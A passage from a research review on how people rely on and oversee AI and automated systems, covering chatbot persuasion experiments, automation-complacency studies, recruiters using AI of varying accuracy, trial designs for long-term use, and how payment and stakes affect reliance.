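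Experiment 4 was the best test of change over time, because people's own answers to the early and late questions were about equally hard to give up. It used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, and adults recruited online. In the first conversation, 83% of those who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it.

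That conclusion seems a little too strong. The chatbots argued for the right answer more often in the first conversation than in the last, which inflates the starting figure. In conversations where the chatbot was equally likely to argue for either answer, it persuaded 74% of people at the start. By the end, that had risen to 90% for chatbots with a perfect record and fallen to 55% for those with a mixed one. A perfect record therefore raised persuasion about as much as a mixed record lowered it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the gain was only borderline when they used all the first conversations as the baseline.

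Both changes fit the calibration account, since people moved in the direction of the evidence they received. The high starting point counts against a slow loss of distrust during the experiment, but people may have lost any distrust earlier, since many had presumably used a chatbot before.

The questionnaires support the coexistence account. In Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation. The always-wrong chatbot averaged 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 out of 7), but followed both equally. This gap between ratings and behavior is partly understandable, because a person who is very unsure of her own answer may have nothing better to go on than an adviser she doubts.

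People were also bad at working out why a chatbot was wrong. In Experiment 1, those who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for ordinary error may not be cautious enough.

In Experiment 4, some participants talked to another participant instead of a chatbot. These human advisers persuaded 50% of people in the first conversation, and their record made little difference after that: they persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. People reacted more strongly to the chatbot's errors, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would expect, but a chatbot that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right. However, the human advisers were not experts. Their messages were typically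 a quarter as long as the chatbot's, and they sometimes supported a right answer with an invented fact.

The experiments are a limited guide to everyday use. The first three used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and students who earned nothing extra for right answers. The researchers told the chatbots to defend false claims, whereas a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake may back down when questioned. The chatbots still abandoned a false answer in about 2% of first conversations and 13% of fifth ones, which accounts for some of the apparent resistance late in a session.

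Five short conversations also cannot show what happens over months. Because participants weren't allowed to look anything up, the experiments measured how readily people defer, but not whether they check less. The erosion account is mainly about checking, so it could still be right about what happens over a year at work.

### How errors affect later reliance

Relying less on an adviser after an error helps people only if the adviser is likely to be wrong again. After a rare mistake by a good adviser, it makes their judgments worse. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found this effect among people who could see outcomes. When they had relied on an AI's estimate that turned out to be further off than their own, they relied on the AI less in the next task, and their next prediction was worse.

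Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, studied how people recover from one bad error in advice. Over ten rounds, 87 people in Britain managed flood protection along a river and forecast its water level, losing money for every centimetre they were off. Half saw advice labelled as an algorithm's, and half saw the same numbers labelled as an expert's. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, and good in the other nine.

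The error did not lower the weight participants gave to advice any more for the algorithm than for the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, that weight rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm. Both results are imprecise, since the margin of error on the 0.28 runs from about zero to 0.57 and the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference straight after the error. Participants also saw a record that few chatbots come with, the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which would have shown them that the first mistake was unusual.

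In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human. This gap was large at first and tended to shrink. People could have grown more tolerant of the bad algorithm, which would be an erosion of distrust, but the gap could also have shrunk because they gave up on the inaccurate humans too.

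*Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* reports that people who rejected an algorithm's advice were consistently more likely to reject it again, whereas people who accepted it responded to how the decision turned out. An early rejection could therefore lead one person to keep ignoring an algorithm while someone else with the same algorithm continues to learn from its results.

The evidence on whether early errors do more damage than late ones is mixed:

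- In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), first impressions mattered only for people who knew the subject. Those who saw the system's mistakes first began with low trust, and just 8 of 27 described even a slight increase later. Those who saw it succeed first were more forgiving of later mistakes. Novices may simply not have recognised the errors.
- A project summary from Indiana University, *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, also reports that early mistakes cost more trust than late ones.
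- A small student project at the Berlin University Alliance found the opposite for trust, which was higher when the error came early. The weight of advice did not differ.

If early errors do matter more than later ones, better AI would change people's first impressions as well as their average experience. More new users would see no errors at first, and people who start that way seem to forgive later mistakes more easily.

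Whether an AI fails at easy or hard tasks may affect people's reliance on it less than one would expect. Current AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, and the easy failures could be especially off-putting. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

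Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People's stated expectations of AI did fall more after easy failures, so they seem to have noticed the type of failure but barely changed what they would pay.

The number of errors had only a small effect on bids. People bid 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a try would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people undervalued the best version of the tool most. Between one failure and five, bids fell by 22% while the value of a try fell by 44%. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which would explain low bids in general, and ten diagrams are limited evidence. Still, this looks like poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, with trust changing less than the tool's performance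 did.

The order of errors can also affect trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an experiment with robots, a severe failure reduced trust more when it followed a mild one. People's ratings of the robot's intelligence depended only on its latest performance. Earlier errors can apparently affect how much someone trusts a machine without affecting how they judge its ability.

### Measuring the effect of long use

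*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure reliance over repeated use. Ordinary trials of AI assistance are also poorly suited to detecting change. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm.

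By a doctor's tenth month with an AI, her patients, colleagues and workload may have changed. Comparing that month with her first day therefore cannot separate the effects of long use from the effects of those other changes. A comparison with a doctor who never had the AI gives its total effect, but this combines the benefit of having the AI with any effects of long use.

A common alternative is to show the AI's advice on a random selection of each doctor's cases. But if seeing that advice weakens a doctor's own skill, she does worse on the cases without advice, and the AI looks more useful than it is.

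Wang and Baiocchi propose giving people the AI for different periods. Some have it throughout and some never do. Others start at staggered dates, and the rest begin with it and lose it at staggered dates. They call this a stepped double wedge design. Here is a simplified version with invented results for the start of the third month:

| Group | First two months | Start of third month | Correct decisions at the start of the third month |
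|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | 85% |
| Never | No AI | No AI | 80% |
| Late start | No AI | AI | 88% |
| Early stop | AI | No AI | 77% |

All four groups are working at the same time, so the differences between them come from their use of the AI. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

- **Immediate effect:** what the AI does for someone using it for the first time. Here it is 88 − 80, or 8 points.
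- **Habituation effect:** how much two months of use changes the results of people who have the AI. Here it is 85 − 88, or −3 points.
- **Global effect:** the difference between always and never having the AI. Here it is 85 − 80, or 5 points, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- **Skilling effect:** how past use affects people once the AI is gone. Here it is 77 − 80, or −3 points.

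An ordinary trial that compared only the first two groups would show a benefit of 5 points. It would not show that the benefit started at 8 points or that people had become worse at working alone.

A negative habituation effect would not be enough to confirm the erosion account, because it could mean either that doctors are accepting more of the AI's mistakes or that they have tired of its alerts and started ignoring good ones. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to record separately how often doctors follow right and wrong advice. If the AI is very accurate, they might need to plant errors to see enough wrong advice.

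The algorithm in this design also stays the same throughout the trial. This helps isolate the effect of long use but is hard to arrange with commercial chatbots. Jones and colleagues had to switch models between their third and fourth experiments because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. A hospital running a year-long trial would need its supplier to agree not to change the model, and by the end its doctors might be using a much better one at home.

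## Experiments that vary how reliable the machine is

A few of the repeated-advice experiments compared better and worse advisers, but they mostly measured how closely people followed the advice. The number of machine mistakes people catch matters more for oversight. Psychologists studying cockpit automation have measured this since the early 1990s by giving some people a more reliable machine than others and counting the failures each group noticed.

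### Watching gauges while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the best-known of these studies. In it, 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected any malfunctions it detected. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system switched.

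*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, gives the details. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The system caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability, leaving two for the participant, and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving seven. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds unless someone corrected it. The researchers told all participants that the system was not completely reliable.

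Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives an average detection rate of 33% for constant reliability and 82% for alternating reliability. The researchers had expected a difference because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly see something in the same form stop questioning their first impression of it.

They were more surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference. Under the calibration account, reliance follows accuracy, so people whose system missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes should have watched it more closely than people whose system missed two. With only 24 people divided among the conditions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

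The results don't fit the erosion account neatly either. Both groups were good at spotting malfunctions when they monitored the gauges without automation. Once the automation took over, the constant group detected few malfunctions throughout, while the alternating group soon improved to over 80%. The gap widened because the alternating group learned to watch the automation and the constant group did not. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating group.

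When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. People could evidently recognise a failure when they looked at the gauge, so they missed failures when they had other tasks because they were looking elsewhere. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the display. People still missed failures when the gauges were moved to the centre of the screen.

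Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that looking away from a reliable machine can be sensible, because watching it takes time from other work. The 1992 instructions told participants to focus on steering and fuel, although they also had to supervise the gauges. But the constant group steered and managed fuel no better than the alternating group, so if they monitored less in order to do those tasks better, the researchers measured no benefit.

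A person whose only job is to review AI output may therefore stay more alert than one who reviews it between other tasks. Many organisations adopt AI to free staff for other work, so their reviewers have other tasks to do as well.

### Reliability closer to that of real systems

A system that misses one malfunction in eight is poor by the standards of real cockpits. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability in two studies where people watched simulated aircraft displays while flying by hand. People monitored the displays very badly. They did worse as they gained experience with the system, and worse on displays that took more thought to read. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

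Bailey's 2004 dissertation on the same two studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, adds that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it were worse at monitoring overall. In the second study, participants had to notice a single failure over three sessions, a task similar to supervising a very reliable machine.

The decline in monitoring with experience is some of the better laboratory evidence for the erosion account. But people whose trust was well calibrated would also have watched less after more uneventful sessions, so the decline alone does not show which of the two accounts is right.

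Trust changed along with behaviour in these studies, which counts against the coexistence account. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* found otherwise. Participants responded to a system's alerts about simulated heart-rate tracings. Depending on the group, the system had low reliability, had high reliability or made just one error. Nobody in the single-error group rejected the one wrong alert, yet trust ratings did not differ between the three groups. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust would therefore not have detected this overreliance.

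Even an unreliable machine can make people worse at noticing problems than they would be without one. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment by May and colleagues in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but at every level of reliability they caught fewer than people who did the task manually.

How much of the task the machine does also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. Some of the systems only gathered or analysed information, while others recommended an action or carried it out. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and tended to have less work, but they knew less about the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing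 what to do.

An AI program that summarises a patient's test results is on one side of that boundary, and one that picks the treatment is on the other. Someone who chooses the treatment herself must understand the results, so she is better placed to notice that something is wrong. If she only approves the program's choice, she can do her job on most days without understanding them. An organisation could therefore weaken oversight by giving the same model a larger role, even if the model's accuracy did not change.

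### When a more reliable machine lets more errors through

People can also miss errors just because errors are rare, even without a machine to trust. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed this mainly to people becoming more willing to answer that no tool was there, rather than becoming worse at telling tools from other objects.

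But people can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through, because there are fewer to miss. As in the cost model, the share of cases with an escaped error is p(1 − d), with *p* the error rate and *d* the share of errors caught. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, provide a useful case. In their second experiment, 36 students monitored gauges that an automatic system corrected, much as in the 1993 study. The system failed to detect either 10% or 35% of the malfunctions. Here are the escaped errors in the three sets of experiments:

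| Experiment | Condition | Errors or targets, *p* | Share caught, *d* | Escaped, p(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Alternating reliability | 28.1% | 82% | 5.1% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Constant high reliability | 12.5% | 33% | 8.4% |
| Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues | Low reliability | 35% | 90.9% | 3.2% |
| Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues | High reliability | 10% | 79.6% | 2.0% |
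| Wolfe and colleagues | Common targets | 50% | 93% | 3.5% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Rare targets | 1% | 70% | 0.3% |

In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people using the more reliable system missed more than twice the share of failures that people using the less reliable one missed. But the more reliable system failed less than a third as often, so fewer failures went undetected overall. In their first experiment, which had a similar design, they found no significant effect of reliability on detection.

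The rows from Parasuraman and colleagues show the opposite. The system with constant high reliability made fewer than half as many errors as the alternating one, but about 65% more malfunctions went undetected. This seems to be because the system was predictable rather than because it was reliable. The 33% detection rate is an average over both constant groups. If it holds for each of them, the high-reliability system was much safer than the low-reliability one, letting through 8.4% of all malfunctions compared with 29.3%.

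The implications for AI depend on whether its reliability seems constant to users. A chatbot that answers one kind of question very well and another poorly might keep people alert, as the alternating system did. But people could notice when the alternating system became less reliable because its failures were visible on a gauge, whereas a chatbot's answers may look exactly the same when it is performing poorly as when it is performing well.

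By the same formula, a more reliable machine lets more errors through only if the share people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. People can miss at most all of the errors, so once the new machine's error rate is below the share that used to escape, fewer errors get through even if everyone stops checking. With the low-reliability system of Bailey and colleagues, 3.2% of malfunctions escaped. Replacing it with a system that failed 3% of the time would have let fewer errors through even if nobody checked.

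An improvement in an AI is most likely to backfire when it is modest and the reviewers are careful. If the AI's error rate falls tenfold, more errors can escape only if reviewers were catching over 90% of them before. Reviewers who were already missing half can at most double their miss rate. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and the pooled experiments on automation suggest that people are also less prepared to deal with a failure when it comes.

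### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper, studied the same problem with AI advice instead of gauges. It starts with a model of a recruiter who decides whether to interview candidates. Each candidate is either good or bad, and an AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good candidates. The number *a* measures the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the scores are uninformative, and as *a* grows they become almost certain. If half of the candidates are good, the chance that one with score *s* is good is

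s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can go by this probability, or she can examine the candidate at a cost *C*. In the model, examining a candidate always reveals the truth. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, examining a candidate is worthwhile only when the probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so she examines fewer candidates.

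Suppose examining a candidate costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. The model then implies:

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 5% | 0.4% |

Decisions get worse as the AI goes from poor to good, and better again as it becomes excellent. The recruiter benefits each time the AI improves, once her effort is counted, so she has no reason to object. The result depends on how much effort it takes to examine a candidate. If that effort is set at 0.3 instead of 0.1, improving the AI from 75% to 85% accuracy reduces wrong decisions from 9.0% to 7.1%.

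Dell'Acqua also shows that algorithm aversion improves decisions in this model, because a recruiter who underrates the AI examines candidates she would otherwise have skipped and judges them correctly. But this follows from the assumption that a person who makes an effort is never wrong, whereas real recruiters often make mistakes even when they try.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 résumés and decided whom to interview for a job that required strong mathematics. The résumés described real participants in an OECD survey that had tested their mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer.

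Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters practised on 12 résumés with feedback, the last eight of them with the AI, and then assessed 32 without feedback. The results below cover those 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. They are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics:

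| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The paper's main finding is that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for the finding comes from a score that also counts how confident recruiters were, and it is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more adjustments).

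The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent nearly 40% less time on each résumé than those with the weaker one. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so "falling asleep" is slightly misleading, and it is more accurate to say that the weaker AI slowed people down. Recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more of the information in the résumés, and the extra time they took shrank from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the task to 7.8 in the second.

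The two groups of recruiters were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistake. Those with the weaker AI, which was wrong on 25% of résumés, caught about 95% of its errors, while those with the better AI, which was wrong on 15%, caught about 52%. Recruiters therefore accepted wrong recommendations on about 1% of résumés with the weaker AI and 7% with the better one. You can work out how often they rightly overrode the AI by adding their share of right decisions to the AI's error rate, subtracting the share of recommendations they followed, and halving the result. This gives 23.7% of résumés for the weaker AI and 7.8% for the better one, and dividing these by each AI's error rate gives the share of errors caught.

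By this measure, recruiters with the better AI let more errors through. Those with the weaker AI rejected more correct recommendations, on about 23% of résumés compared with 18%, so the two groups ended up with nearly the same accuracy. The 95% figure looks too high for an AI whose mistakes, according to the instructions, were on close calls. The exact sizes are therefore doubtful, but the difference is large enough that it is probably real.

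Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the better AI. They overrode it too often overall, rejecting a good deal of its correct advice, but they also accepted nearly half of its mistakes. Under Guo and colleagues' distinction, most of the loss came from picking the wrong cases to override.

The wording of the instructions is a more serious problem. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these descriptions affected recruiters more than the difference between 75% and 85% did. If so, a company could describe its better AI less favorably instead of using a weaker one. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the differences in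 time and effort are more likely to.

Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. It raised their share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8) because they overrode it more. Dell'Acqua reports no direct test of these differences, and comparing small subgroups often produces patterns that later studies fail to find.

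In the later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the quality of their own information barely fell. This supports the model's account of effort better than its prediction about accuracy. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI seems better, but weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions overall.

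### From gauges to written answers

Experiments with generative AI have also varied the quality of its output, but usually to see how willing people are to use it. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues randomly varied how often the tool failed, and people bid less for it after seeing more failures. The experiment did not test whether they could spot a bad diagram.

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students in a Japanese laboratory estimated how much of a news article a human had written and how much GPT-2, an older AI model, had generated. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student and could revise their own. Students gave more weight to GPT-4's estimates than to other students' estimates, and GPT-4's were also better. Their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

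In a later round, Fu and Hanaki added advice from language experts. Students in this round relied on GPT-4 less than students in the first round had, and reliance on the experts was between those two levels. Fu and Hanaki attribute the drop to changing beliefs about how well AI detects AI-written text. This is a small counterexample to the idea that reliance only grows. However, the rounds involved different students, and the quality of advice depended on who gave it, so neither the comparison between rounds nor the one between advisers isolates the effect of quality as random assignment would.

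A cleaner comparison is between questions the same AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 46 of which it answered correctly. Seeing the model's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 questions and by 5.3 points on the other 76, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The advice did not measurably lower accuracy on the 76 questions, but people still adopted wrong AI answers more often than not, even though human judgment was most needed there.

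Can results about gauges tell us anything about people reading an AI's argument? It helps to divide the chance of catching an error into two parts:

d = chance of looking × chance of recognising the error after looking

In the gauge experiments, people who looked at the gauge almost always noticed when the pointer was far from the centre, so nearly all the variation in detection came from attention. But a person can read every word of a written argument and still miss the mistake.

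Suppose a reviewer checks half of the cases. If she recognises 90% of the errors in those cases, she catches 45% of all errors, and checking every case would raise that to 90%. If she recognises only 20%, she catches 10% of all errors, and checking every case would raise that to only 20%.

Recent experiments suggest that recognizing errors is often the harder part. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent as it wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, meaning one that caused no visible failure. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. The number of defects they caught varied a good deal from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same.

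*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports something similar in three studies of people who checked an AI agent's steps. They missed small errors with large consequences. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a language model's answers to difficult specialist questions. AI-written suggestions about what to look into did not help them overall, and people who had the suggestions did worse in the first round.

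The comparison with gauges works best for an AI agent that runs in the background while its supervisor does something else. The supervisor may not check it at all, and the cockpit experiments are probably a fair guide to what happens then. They are less informative about someone reading a legal memo, who can take as long as she likes rather than ten seconds.

The gauge experiments also made failures equally easy to see at every level of reliability. AI mistakes will probably become harder to recognise as models improve, because better models tend to stop making the obvious ones first. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors even if they pay as much attention as before.

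## Experiments with higher stakes and with professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far had only small sums at risk and knew little about the subject. A radiologist or a judge has more reason to be careful and more of the knowledge needed to check a machine's judgment. If higher stakes or expertise protect people from overreliance, studies of students and online volunteers exaggerate the risk that professionals will fail to catch a machine's errors at work.

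To raise the stakes, some researchers pay participants for right answers, and others describe a case in which a mistake would hurt someone else, without changing the participant's pay. A few tell participants they will be held accountable for their decisions. Payment mostly affects how people use an AI's answer, while a description of harm mostly affects whom they say they would rather consult.

### Paying people to be right

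In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model that the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

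In three of the five experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. Study 2 explained these rules once, while Studies 3 and 4 repeated them at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Study | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
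|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI available, people almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, and paying them reversed only a little of this. In Study 3, AI lowered the share of questions people declined to answer by 30 percentage points, and payment raised it by 6. In Study 2, payment had no detectable effect on how often people declined. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on people with AI than on people without it, but the increases were similar.

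Under these rules, answering raises your expected earnings only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and declined 41%, so 46% of the answers they gave were right. Those with AI got 16% right and declined 8%, so 17% of their answers were right. At the stated rates, participants would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

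Payment made people rely on the AI less. In Study 3, paid participants asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and the share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. In Study 4, where participants couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, the share rose from 7% to 14%. Payment didn't change the share of right answers among people without AI in either study. Some people evidently had useful knowledge but set it aside for the AI's answer unless they had money at stake.

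Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI could not have been sensible because its advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Newer models often got five of the six questions right, so it was not foolish to expect good answers from an AI. The better evidence of overreliance is that people with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it (10% against 28% in the unpaid groups of Study 2), so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. People with AI were also far more confident (76 out of 100, compared with 30).

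Logic puzzles are a fairer test, because people can check the AI's answer by working through the problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

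In their first experiment, with 359 people, participants without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Participants with AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer four times out of five.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would help. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and also learned immediately whether each answer was right.

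| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right AI answers adopted, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants with money and feedback accepted more of the right answers and rejected more of the wrong ones than participants without either, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower with a wrong AI than when they worked alone, compared with a drop of 12 points for the other participants. That difference could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that motivated people lose less accuracy than others when the AI is wrong. They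 were more accurate than the others with a wrong AI mainly because they were better at the puzzles.

Shaw and Nave always gave money and feedback together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Feedback probably accounted for much of the effect, because it exposed the AI's mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback without payment made people warier of a bad chatbot. The distinction matters when applying the result to workplaces, where people often have strong reasons to get a decision right but seldom learn immediately whether they did.

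High-stakes decisions are often urgent. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy from 52% to 39% among people with access to AI. But the limit did not make them noticeably more likely to defer to the AI. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without.

People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to consult it and to adopt its wrong answers. A strict version of the coexistence account, in which stated trust does not predict behaviour, is therefore wrong for this task.

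### Describing graver consequences

Participants become more likely to choose a human adviser when an experiment describes serious harm to other people. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told 143 students that an algorithm performed a service successfully 70% of the time and human experts 60% of the time, and asked which should do it. The researchers had thought that serious consequences might make people think harder and so choose the better option more often.

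Each student saw one of six services. Mistakes could be grave in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and would matter less in the other three (matchmaking, recipe selection and weather forecasting). A success earned the student €4 whatever the service, so the algorithm was always the better choice. Yet 49% of the students who saw a high-stakes service chose the human experts, compared with 29% of the other students.

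The services differed in other ways besides their stakes, and students may have doubted that doctors really do worse than a program. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing only the consequences. They asked 150 students to choose an adviser for a company's difficult business decision, either a consultant who succeeded 60% of the time or a program that succeeded 70% of the time. The consultant was chosen by 17% of students when the decision hardly mattered to the company and by 31% when the company's survival was at risk.

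The second result is borderline (p = 0.056). The gap was wider among the 99 business students, at 12% against 36%, but a difference within a subgroup is weaker evidence than one in the whole sample. A success paid €1, so choosing the consultant cost students only 10 cents on average. Even with the company's survival at risk, more than two thirds chose the program.

People can also have sensible reasons to prefer a human when the stakes are high. A success rate measures how often an adviser fails, but not how badly, so a manager could reasonably fear that the program's failures would be more disastrous than the consultant's. Filiz and colleagues count every choice of the human as a mistake because it lowered the student's expected pay in the experiment, but the same choice wouldn't always lower a real company's expected returns.

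The best-known evidence in medicine is *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). Participants were less willing to use care from an AI than similar care from a human. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a worry that AI will neglect what is unusual about a patient. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it.

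Researchers then disputed how strong this resistance is. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined three of the studies, in which people compared a human with an alternative on a seven-point scale. Scores above 4 meant that they preferred the alternative. The average scores were 4.6 to 5.3 when the alternative was an AI with a somewhat better record, and 5.5 to 6.0 when the AI's record was much better. People preferred the AI as long as they knew it was better, though less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human.

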